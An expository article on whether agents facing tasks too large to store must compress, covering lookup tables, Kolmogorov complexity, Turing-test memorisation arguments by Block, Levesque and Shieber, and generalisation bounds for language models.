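# Compression and generalisation when a task is too large for an agent to store

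## What it means for a task to exceed what an agent can represent

An agent is any system that maps what it has observed to an answer or an action, such as a thermostat, a chess program, a language model or a foraging animal. Many tasks present an agent with more distinct situations than it can store separate answers for. Researchers in machine learning, information theory and cognitive science disagree about whether such an agent has to compress what it knows, and whether compression is what lets it handle situations it has never met. Their main terms have exact definitions in information theory but are used much more loosely in conversation, and one small task is enough to make their meanings precise.

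In that task the agent receives 40 bits and has to answer yes or no. There are $2^{40}$ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. A "question" here is any function that assigns a yes or a no to each input.

### Tables and capacity

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The crudest policy is a lookup table, which has a separate entry for every possible input. The textbook chapter *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search* gives two examples: a chess player who has one fixed move for each board position, and a doctor who prescribes a fixed medication for each combination of sex, age, smoking history and blood sugar. For the 40-bit task, each entry is a single bit. If the entries are stored in input order, the inputs don't need to be stored, and the table takes $2^{40}$ bits, or about 137 gigabytes. The table is this size for any yes-or-no question about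 40 bits, however simple. Each additional input bit doubles the size, so a table for 80 bits would take about 150 billion terabytes.

Whether 137 gigabytes is a lot depends on the agent's representational capacity, the number of bits it can hold about its task. A hard disk's capacity is its size. A neural network's capacity is harder to determine, because its parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) do not work as separate storage cells. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training small language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and increasing the amount of data until the models could absorb no more. GPT-type models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the physical storage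 never became usable memory.

The constant is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) studies grokking, or delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training data long before it succeeds on new data. It applied the same kind of test to its own family of small transformers and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, which it treats as an amount achieved rather than a ceiling. If either rate carried over to far larger models, which is a bold assumption, a network would need roughly 300 billion parameters to hold the 40-bit table at the higher rate and 1.4 trillion at the lower.

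### Descriptions shorter than the table

Suppose instead that the question is parity, meaning whether the number of ones is odd. The Python expression `bin(x).count("1")%2` answers this for any input in 19 characters, or 152 bits. The table and the expression give identical answers on all 1.1 trillion inputs but differ in description length, the number of bits in a description from which one can rebuild the data or the policy. The gap widens as the task grows. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a table needs an entry for every input tested, while a program for the function stays the same length.

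Compression means replacing a description with a shorter one. It is lossless if the original can be fully recovered, as with a zip archive, and lossy if some detail is permanently lost, as with a JPEG photograph. An agent can often lose a great deal of detail and still act well. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) argues that a system that only has to choose well must keep the distinctions that would change its choice, but need not be able to reconstruct what it observed. In the parity task, the 550 billion inputs with an odd number of ones all have the same correct answer, so the agent can treat them as one situation. A mapping that merges situations in this way for the purpose of acting is called a state abstraction.

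Tables can be compressed too, so the distinction between a table and a rule is less clear than the parity example suggests. In the discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, one participant proposes a workable test: a compressed table is still a table if one can point to the row for each input. The parity expression has no such rows to point to.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. The 152 bits above understate the description length because they leave out the Python interpreter, but the interpreter is the same size for every function and is tiny compared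 with 137 gigabytes.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves this with a version of Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number not describable in twenty syllables", a phrase that describes the number in sixteen. Suppose such a program existed and was a million bits long. Someone could wrap it in a loop that tries strings one after another, prints the first whose complexity exceeds two million bits, and stops. The wrapped program would consist of the original million bits, a few instructions, and some forty bits to write down the number two million. It would be far shorter than two million bits but would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

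A one-sided test is still possible. Exhibiting a short program proves that the complexity is at most that program's length. However, *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that there is no general way to certify that no shorter program exists.

### Why most questions have no short rule

Parity is a lucky case, and a count of the available descriptions is enough to prove it. There is one description of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on, which makes $2^k - 1$ descriptions shorter than $k$ bits. Write $N$ for the length of the full table, $2^{40}$ bits. Each way of filling the table is a different function, so there are $2^N$ functions. A description rebuilds at most one of them. To shorten a function's table by more than 20 bits, one needs a description of fewer than $N - 20$ bits, and there are fewer than $2^{N-20}$ of those. The share of functions that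 can have one is therefore below

$$\frac{2^{N-20}}{2^N} = 2^{-20},$$

or less than one in a million.

A 20-bit saving shortens a 137-gigabyte file by less than three bytes. The share of files that can be shortened by one gigabyte is below one in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Bédard notes that even these figures overstate the share, because many short programs never halt, print something of the wrong length, or duplicate one another's output. If programs must mark their own end, as in Grünwald and Vitányi's version, the one-in-a-million bound also covers savings of exactly 20 bits.

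If someone fills the table by tossing a coin for each entry, the result almost certainly has no description much shorter than the table itself. Almost all functions are incompressible in this way, but that count gives every function equal weight, and agents are more likely to meet some functions than others. In *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, Turner, Arumugam and colleagues make the same objection to the No Free Lunch theorem, a well-known proof that no algorithm does well across every possible task. They argue that structure in nature makes some tasks far likelier than others. How often agents meet incompressible functions is therefore an empirical question.

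### Three ways a task can stand to an agent

Let the agent's capacity be $C$ bits, the full table $T$ bits, and the shortest adequate description $K$ bits. $K$ exceeds $T$ by at most a small constant, because the table is itself a description. That leaves three possibilities for how $C$ compares with $K$ and $T$.

- The table fits ($T \le C$). An agent with 200 gigabytes to spare can store every answer, and whether the question has any structure makes no difference to it.
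- The table does not fit but a rule does ($K \le C < T$). This is the position of an agent with one gigabyte that faces parity.
- No adequate description fits ($C < K$). This is the position of the same one-gigabyte agent when it faces the coin-toss function.

Whether an agent can store enough to do a task depends on what accuracy counts as "adequate". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that 90% accuracy on a task may take far less information than 100%, a trade-off that Kolmogorov complexity does not naturally express. Take a function that answers yes on a random one in a hundred inputs and no on the rest. An exact description needs about 11 gigabytes, too much for the one-gigabyte agent. But the policy "always say no" is right 99% of the time and takes almost no storage, so tolerating a 1% error rate makes an impossible task trivial.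 For the coin-toss function, even 90% accuracy takes about 0.53 bits per entry, or 73 gigabytes, by the standard formula of rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression.

Saying that a task "exceeds the agent's representation" may mean either that the table is too big for the agent to store or that every adequate description is. For the one-gigabyte agent, the phrase applies equally to parity and the coin-toss function, but they call for opposite responses. The agent should look for the rule in parity, whereas the coin-toss function has no rule to find, so the agent can only get more memory, consult something outside itself or accept mistakes. Much of the disagreement over whether large tasks force compression comes from this ambiguity, because one side is picturing tasks like parity and the other is picturing tasks like coin tosses.

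Nor can anyone always tell the two apart by inspection. Encrypt each 40-bit input with a modern cipher under a secret 128-bit key, and let the first bit of the result be the answer. No known practical test would distinguish the resulting table from coin tosses, although a short cipher program and the key describe it completely. An agent that has failed to find a rule has not learned that there is none. (Nor does a short rule's existence guarantee that a learner will find it from examples; parity is notorious for this.)

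"Capacity" has a second meaning that is easily confused with the first. Turner and colleagues use it for the number of bits that an agent's internal representation keeps about its current state, and define a task's complexity as the smallest number that permits optimal behaviour. In their simplest example, an agent on a line whose rewards all lie to the right can "always move right" and needs no information about where it is. If there are rewards on both sides, it needs 1 bit to know when to switch direction, and with less it cannot behave optimally. By this measure, parity and the coin-toss function are equally easy, because in both the representation only needs to carry the 1-bit answer. They differ enormously in how much storage the mapping from input to answer takes, which the measure does not count.

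### Compression without generalisation, and the reverse

Generalisation is correct performance on inputs that the agent was not trained on or given answers for. Memorisation is storing information about particular examples rather than about the process that produced them. A correct answer alone is not enough to tell which of the two produced it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a language model that has seen the value of $2^{100}$ in training. It may have stored the digits, or it may be able to do the multiplication.

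Their way of separating the two is to count bits. They ask how many bits it takes to write down an example with the help of a reference model that captures the general process, and how many fewer it takes once the trained model is available as well. The saving is what the trained model has memorised. In the 40-bit task, a reference that knows parity already predicts every parity answer, so there is nothing left to save. For the coin-toss function no reference helps, each answer costs a full bit, and every bit the trained model saves is memorisation. (They also use the word "generalisation" for the information a model holds about the process, which is a statement about its contents and not, as here, about its performance.)

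Compression is a different property from generalisation. A zip file of a thousand inputs and their answers may be much smaller than the original list, but it doesn't predict the answer to input 1,001.

For the reverse case, suppose the question is whether the 40 bits, read as a number, exceed 700 billion. A nearest-neighbour learner stores all its examples and answers each new input with the answer of the closest stored one. With a thousand random examples, it gets only about one new input in two thousand wrong, and those errors fall near the threshold. It does this without compressing its data, since it keeps all 41,000 bits of examples, which are hundreds of times longer than the rule. Its success depends on an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the same data. Here the bias is that close inputs share an answer. That bias fails for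 parity if "close" means differing in few bits, because flipping any single bit reverses the answer.

A defender of compression could reply that the learner still holds a compressed policy, even though it stores its examples uncompressed. Those 41,000 bits and the short nearest-neighbour procedure together specify a policy for 1.1 trillion inputs, and they are far shorter than the table. Whether this counts as generalising without compression depends on whether "compression" refers to the examples or to the policy.

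One position is that compression is unavoidable, because an agent that does well on a task larger than its memory must be storing something shorter than a full lookup table. Another is that generalisation does not depend on compression, because a learner with the right bias can keep every example and still answer correctly on new ones. A third is that an agent can add memory or keep adjusting instead of compressing. *Life, uh, Finds a Way* (Baranski and Tani, 2024) suggests this with agents that handle rare or one-off problems by searching through possible behaviours in real time.

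## The argument that large tasks cannot be solved by stored answers

To show that an agent must compress a large task, one has to rule out a store that already contains every answer. Philosophers and computer scientists worked out most of this argument while debating the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its typed conversation from a human's. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that one could in principle build a machine with an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible stimulus (quoted in Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). With a suitable "dictionary", the machine would satisfy Turing's criterion without doing anything most people would call thinking.

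### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) turned the remark into a design for a machine. It starts from every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, an enormous but finite set. A large and clever team keeps the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block also describes a more compact version, which stores a tree with a branch for everything the judge might say next and one reply on each branch.

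The machine has a sensible answer to whatever the judge types, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that no pattern of behaviour is enough to establish intelligence, even counting what the agent would have done in situations that never arose, because intelligence also depends on how the agent produces the behaviour. The same design, with a longer list, could in principle get a robot through an hour of life, because senses with a finite resolution can deliver only finitely many different inputs in that time.

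If a machine could solve a large task by looking up every answer in a stored list, a perfect score on that task would not be evidence that an agent compresses anything. Whether such a machine could exist depends on how long the list is.

### The Summation Room

*Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009) challenges John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book. Possible conversations are hard to count, so Levesque replaces conversation with arithmetic. In his Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums. The person is given Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number on the list to find the chapter, the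 second to find the section, and each later number to go one level deeper. After the twentieth, the person finds a number of up to twelve digits and copies it out, which always gives the correct sum without any adding.

Book A needs $(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about $10^{100}$, so each atom would have to hold $10^{100}$ sums. (The usual estimate is nearer $10^{80}$, which would require $10^{120}$ sums per atom.) Listing each combination only once, since order doesn't affect the sum, would divide the book's length by only about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ and leave some $4 \times 10^{181}$ entries. Levesque also considers a partial table with $10^{20}$ entries, which he took to be the limit of what engineers could build. A random list of numbers has about one chance in $10^{180}$ of being in it.

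Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten grid with the sum of every pair of single digits, and four short procedures. The first looks up a pair of digits in the grid. The second uses three such lookups to add a digit to a three-digit number. The third adds up a column of twenty digits, and the fourth works through the ten columns from right to left, carrying as it goes. Adding up a list takes 600 lookups in a grid of 100 entries, and the method gives the right answer for all $10^{200}$ lists. A person can follow it without ever having heard of addition. Levesque argues that someone who memorised the pamphlet would still have learned to add, but that someone who somehow memorised Book A would not.

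The argument depends on the size of the task. There are only $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a barely feasible machine could store the answer to every two-number sum, and its correct answers would not show that it adds. Levesque's Book C includes that table, and its reader looks up the running total together with each new number on the list. He counts this as real addition in base ten billion instead of base ten. In his view, Books B and C differ from Book A because a reader could easily adapt them to lists of any length, while Book A only covers the lists printed in it.

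Levesque then claims that once lookup is impossible, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that people would call any such procedure addition. The count of entries proves that Book A cannot exist, but he offers this account of what all the feasible books have in common as his own answer, without a proof.

### From a sample to a general ability

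No tester can check $10^{200}$ sums, so a few hundred correct answers have to serve as evidence about the rest. Shieber uses an analogy to explain how they can. Someone throws 100 darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If 75 land on red, the patch is unlikely to cover less than half the board.

To make this exact, say that an agent has a general ability if it responds correctly to at least half of all possible inputs. The tester draws $k$ inputs uniformly at random and passes any agent that gets more than three-quarters of them right. An agent that only just lacks the ability fails on half of all inputs, so one expects it to fail $k/2$ times. To pass, it must fail fewer than $k/4$ times, half the expected number. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for repeated independent trials, limits the chance that a count falls short of its expected value $\mu$ by a fraction $\delta$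 to at most $e^{-\mu\delta^2/2}$. With $\mu = k/2$ and $\delta = 1/2$, the chance of a false positive is at most

$$e^{-(k/2)(1/2)^2/2} = e^{-k/16}.$$

For 100 samples that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 samples about 1 in $10^{27}$. The size of the input space does not appear in the formula, so a thousand samples are as informative about $10^{200}$ inputs as about a million. The percentages can change as well. Any gap between the ability in question and the pass mark makes the error shrink exponentially, only at a different rate. (For yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets half of them right, both figures would have to be higher.)

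Memorising the sampled questions would take storage proportional to their total length. Answering half of all $2^n$ questions of $n$ bits from a table takes $2^{n-1}$ entries. Even at one bit per entry, an agent with $C$ bits of memory cannot store that table if $n$ exceeds $\log_2 C + 1$. For an agent with one gigabyte of memory, 34-bit questions are too long.

### How long a conversation the universe could store

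A tester who doesn't know how much memory the agent has can't tell whether the inputs are long enough. Shieber therefore uses the most generous limit he can find, the storage capacity of the universe. Resolving any detail below the Planck scale, about $10^{-35}$ metres, would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. One bit per cube of that size gives $10^{105}$ bits per cubic metre. The region that could have affected any given place since the Big Bang is smaller than $10^{79}$ cubic metres, so it can hold at most $10^{184}$ bits. Shieber raises this to $10^{200}$ bits to be safe.

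The logarithm of $10^{200}$ in base 2 is a little under 670, so a table that filled the universe would cover conversations of about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, or five per word, so that is about 140 words, less than a minute of speech. Each further bit doubles the size of the table, so even if the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, a thousand orders of magnitude more, the limit would rise only to about 800 words.

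McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table's keys can leave out the machine's own replies, because the judge's remarks so far determine them. The 140 words are then all the judge's, so if both sides talk equally, the conversation lasts about twice as long, though it is still very short.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, redid the calculation, measuring the conversation in seconds and accounting for the speed of light. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 17 bits per second, so a table the size of the universe would cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. Signals from most of that table would take millions or billions of years to arrive, so only entries within 37 light-seconds could affect a 37-second conversation. A table of that radius holds fewer bits and covers a shorter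 conversation, which reduces the usable radius again. The calculation settles at 27.1 seconds.

Shieber also tried less generous assumptions. Work on quantum gravity suggests that how much information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume, which lowers the limit further. His last case is a machine that one could at least imagine building.

| Assumed store | Longest conversation it covers |
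|---|---|
| The whole universe, at one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The part from which a signal can arrive during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| The same, with capacity limited by surface area | 18.1 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

(The calculation appears to use about 2.6 times as many Planck lengths per metre as it should. Correcting this lowers the first figure by a quarter of a second, because the result depends only on the logarithm.) Shieber's summary, in the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), is that a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds".

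### How much a pass proves

Passing the test shows that the agent does not rely on storage that grows exponentially with the length of the test. This is much weaker than showing that it has a short description of the task. An agent with one gigabyte of memory that reliably answers a yes-or-no question about 40 bits can't be storing the full 137-gigabyte table. But its policy might still fill all eight billion bits of its memory, even if the question is parity, which needs only 152 bits. Similarly, Books B and C would both pass every test in the Summation Room, although one stores 100 sums and the other $10^{20}$, and a tester who sees only the answers can't tell which book is in use. The argument therefore establishes compression only in the sense of "smaller than the full table", which still allows a huge number of stored special cases.

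A large number of possible inputs doesn't make a task demanding, either. Levesque mentions a conversation partner who answers everything with "I love the Yankees!" and might pass for a fanatical baseball fan. Such an agent isn't a lookup table, but that isn't evidence of any interesting ability.

The sampling step is more fragile because it assumes that the tester draws inputs independently and uniformly from the whole space, as Shieber acknowledges in a note. Levesque's partial table fails because the lists are random. If everyone who used the room took their lists from the same set of published accounts, a table of those accounts would be enough. Shieber expects a judge who adapts each question to the previous answers to need fewer of them, which is plausible if the judge is trying to expose the machine, but many judges aren't. Block recalls Joseph Weizenbaum's program of some 200 lines,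 which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. It so impressed Weizenbaum's secretary that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Shieber also discusses the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared for. Its transcript can look exactly like that of a fair test, so it proves nothing to anyone who didn't choose the questions.

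With conversation, it isn't clear what the whole space should be. McDermott counts about $7 \times 10^{988}$ possible messages of 500 characters and notes that nearly all of them are gibberish. An agent that always typed "Sorry, what?" would respond sensibly to almost every one. The tester therefore has to draw from meaningful messages, and must decide which those are and how often each should come up. Shieber's figure of one bit per character already depends on such a decision, because it describes ordinary English rather than random typing. The Summation Room doesn't have this problem, because every list of digits is a valid question.

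A pass also does not show who did the compressing. Book B is short because generations of people refined column addition and Levesque wrote it down. The person in the room only follows it. Block makes a related distinction. He says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own, even though engineers built it, whereas his conversation machine only repeats what its programmers thought of.

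The compressed knowledge may not even be inside the agent. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. He plays brilliant chess without storing or working out anything. To exclude this kind of outside help, Levesque bars the person in the Summation Room from using a calculator or phoning a friend. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about an agent's memory from its answers has to exclude it too.

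### A possible machine against an actual one

Block anticipated the objection about size. Shieber reports that Block considered amending the definition of intelligence to require that the agent produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion. Block was happy to accept this condition because it concerns what happens inside the agent, and his thesis was that behaviour alone is not enough for intelligence. His claim is about the concept of intelligence, so a single possible counterexample refutes the opposing view, however far-fetched. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head.

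Shieber rejects the physical argument, since the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides, but he grants that logic alone does not exclude the machine. Block is right that good behaviour on a large task doesn't logically entail compression, but Levesque and Shieber are also right that no agent in this universe could pass a long enough, fairly sampled test by looking up complete answers. The physical claim is the relevant one for what real agents must do when a task is too large to store.

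Block also wondered whether programming tricks might make his machine feasible. McDermott examines one, in which the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name again later. A full table needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, for Fred and for every other name. A programmer could merge all of these into one by keeping the name in a variable. But McDermott objects that this is a state abstraction, and that a machine with enough such devices is just an ordinary program.

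He therefore insists that the table be exhaustive, and estimates its size. If each message has at most 85 words, nearly all of them from a vocabulary of 10,000, the judge has about $10^{367}$ choices at each turn. Fifty turns then require roughly $10^{18{,}350}$ entries. (McDermott prints $10^{17{,}500}$, which doesn't follow from his own figures, though the difference has no effect on his argument.)

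His main argument is aimed at Block's toaster. Suppose someone has written an intelligent program that can converse as Aunt Bertha would for an hour-long test. It reads each message, consults its stored knowledge, replies and updates that knowledge. We could replace the instruction "read the next message" with a separate branch for every message the judge could send. The message is then known within each branch, so the reply can be worked out in advance and stored. We could do the same for the second message in every branch, then the third, until the hour runs out. Compilers, the programs that translate code for a computer to run, do this on a small scale when they "unroll" a loop to make it faster.

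By the end of this process, the program has become Block's table. It gives the same replies as before but no longer has a store of knowledge. The fact that Bertha's husband is called Herb used to be a single line, but now appears only as the answer "Herb" in a vast number of branches. McDermott can find no plausible step at which the intelligence disappeared, and concludes that Block isn't entitled to assume the table has none. This conclusion depends on his premise that a computer program could model a human mind, which Searle, for one, would reject.

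Even without that premise, the unrolled table can be described briefly as the original program and the instruction to unroll it for an hour. The ability that produced the table's answers was already compressed before the table existed.

Stored answers must first be worked out or collected from experience. Block imagined a team writing them all down, but McDermott replies that the team would have to be impossibly large, and that the finished machine would only relay its members' thoughts after a delay. Book A has the same problem, because somebody would have to work out the sums before printing them. An agent that had collected answers from experience at a billion per second since the Big Bang would have about $4 \times 10^{26}$ of the $10^{200}$ answers. Unlimited memory would not help, because almost every list it received would be new to it.

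## The argument from learning theory that learning requires compression

An agent that keeps meeting new inputs has to infer their answers from examples it has seen. Several theorems connect the number of examples it needs with how far it can compress them. Some of these theorems measure compression by the number of bits in a description, and others by the number of examples the agent keeps.

### The Occam bound

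In 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of successful learning. A learner receives examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution, each with its correct answer, and outputs a hypothesis about the rule behind them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that hypothesis must be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs from the same distribution. Such a learner is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved that a learner meets this standard if it can efficiently find a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits its examples.

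The core of the argument is a count. Suppose that every hypothesis the learner might output has a description of $b$ bits, so that there are at most $2^b$ of them. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A bad hypothesis fits $m$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any bad hypothesis fits them all is therefore at most $2^b e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ when

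$$m \ge \frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $b = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the numerator is $693 + 4.6$, and the learner needs about 70,000 examples. It can then be 99% sure that a 1,000-bit hypothesis that fits them all is wrong on at most 1% of new inputs. As in Shieber's sampling argument, the number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula. But for the full table of the 40-bit task, $b$ is $2^{40}$ and the formula gives 76 trillion examples, or about 70 for every input that exists, so a learner that fills in a table gets no assurance about the entries it hasn't seen.

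Compression here means that a 1,000-bit hypothesis reproduces 70,000 one-bit labels once the inputs are known. The inputs need not be compressed. Blumer and colleagues allow the hypothesis length $b$ to grow with the number of examples, provided it grows more slowly, for instance as the square root of that number. A hypothesis as long as the list of labels could be the list itself, and the bound would then guarantee nothing.

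The code for writing hypotheses has to be fixed before the examples arrive. Otherwise, a learner could fit any function to the data and then name that function "0". The proof depends on how many hypotheses there are, not on their shortness as such, which is one reason some critics, including Shalizi (2010) in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, deny that it vindicates Occam's razor. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* notes that the setting is also restricted to noiseless examples drawn independently from one distribution.

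### Bounds for language models

Language models make errors even on their training text, so they need a version of the bound that tolerates errors. Suppose that a model trains on $m$ independent examples, that losses lie in a range of width $\Delta$, and that the model takes $L$ bits in a code fixed in advance. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected loss on new examples exceeds its average training loss by at most

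$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + L\ln 2}{2m}}.$$

Such a bound can be correct but useless. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines a bound as vacuous if it is trivial, such as an upper limit above 100% on an error rate. A prompt of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be encoded in only 312 bits, but if someone chooses it using 100 examples, the term added to the error rate is already 105% at $\delta = 0.01$.

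A neural network takes millions or billions of bits to describe. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treating each document as one example. Ordinary file compression left the models far too large for such bounds, so they trained the models in compressed form from the start. The network begins with random weights that a short seed can reproduce, and training adjusts only a small vector of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to the weights. The seed, the vector and a few settings are enough to describe the trained model.

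For a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, this gave a guarantee that it would get at most 96.41% of next tokens wrong, where guessing gets 99.99% wrong. The method also gave non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 849 million parameters. But compression made the models much worse. The compressed 124-million-parameter model had a measured loss of 10.53 bits per token on new text, against 4.35 for the same network trained normally, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. The bound for the normally trained network was 70.76 bits per token, far worse than the 15.62 of random guessing. The theory therefore gave a useful guarantee only for the weaker model, so a vacuous bound is no evidence that a model fails to generalise.

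Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point. Their dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, enough to offset a much longer description of the model. This let them use quantisation, which rounds each trained parameter to a few bits, and obtain non-vacuous bounds for models that write good text and are as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

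The change of unit also weakened the guarantee. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the theorem keeps each training context fixed and bounds the model's average loss if the next token were drawn again. It doesn't cover contexts absent from the training text. Lotfi and colleagues argue that most contexts allow many continuations, so a model can't do well on redrawn tokens just by memorising the originals. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, although GPT-2 comes in only four sizes.

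Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened the token-level bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. The largest term in their limit on the gap between training loss and expected loss is

$$\frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2 \,\ln V,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $b$ the bits per parameter after quantisation and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. In their worked example, with $b = 3$ and $V = 50{,}000$, all the terms together come to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), on top of a training loss of about 2. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. The guarantee is that the model does no worse than choosing among about 45, whereas guessing means choosing among 50,000.

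Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models, starting from 70 million parameters, with each model quantised to 4 bits per parameter. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it failed to quantise properly. The bound improved with size, but its largest term stayed the same because the bits per parameter and the ratio of parameters to tokens were fixed. They suspected that larger models hold less information per parameter, but had only an estimate to support this, not an actual compression code.

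*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a code that describes a model by how to retrain it. At each step, a "student" network generates a numbered series of possible training batches from a known random seed. A "teacher" network, trained on real text, selects one batch, and the student trains on it. The code records only the number of the selected batch. Anyone with the student's starting point, the seed and the list of numbers can repeat the whole training without the teacher. When the two networks nearly agree, the teacher usually selects an early batch, which has a short number, so the code only grows when the student has something to learn.

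At 20 tokens per parameter, this code takes about one bit per parameter, well below the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured as the capacity of GPT-type models. Larger models needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss. On models of up to a billion parameters, the resulting bounds were tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that loses no accuracy. The code also gets longer when a model memorises its training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the penalty for description length rose faster, and the bound was best after about one pass.

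For a model with 247 million parameters, the certified gap was 0.26 nats. This is not directly comparable with Finzi's 1.8, because the model predicted single characters from a set of 96, for which random guessing gives a loss of only 4.6 nats instead of 11. The certificate covers the student but not the teacher. Writing the code out is impractical because the search for suitable batches takes exponentially long, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing the code. This is legitimate because the bound only requires that the code exist.

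Other recent work changes what has to be described. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the pretrained model as given and counts only the bits in the later update to its parameters. A short description then means that the extra training added little information, even if the whole agent is huge. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the ways of choosing $P$ concepts from a pool of $m$, which contributes at most $P\ln(em/P)$ nats, and adds a penalty for what the simplified model misses. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a sharper inequality to models that grade text.

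### From learning back to compression

All these bounds run from compression to generalisation. To claim that learning requires compression, one needs the converse, that anything learnable is also compressible.

Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) restates and strengthens it. The converse covers classes of rules closed under exception lists, meaning that reversing a rule's answer on a few listed inputs gives another rule in the class. The idea is to run the PAC learner on the sample itself, with a small permitted error. The learner's hypothesis then gets only a few examples wrong, and one can append those as exceptions. The rule and its exceptions together fit every example and are much shorter than the list of labels. Compression in this sense allows a good deal of rote storage, as long as the list of exceptions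 grows more slowly than the sample.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced another kind of compression in 1986. In a sample compression scheme of size $k$, the learner keeps at most $k$ of its $m$ labelled examples and discards the rest. A fixed procedure must then turn the kept examples into a hypothesis that gives the right label for all $m$. The nearest-neighbour learner that judged whether a 40-bit number exceeds 700 billion can be compressed this way. It stored a thousand examples, but only the largest number labelled "no" and the smallest labelled "yes" affect its answers. With those two, it would answer all 1.1 trillion inputs exactly as before, so its 41,000 bits of examples shrink to 82.

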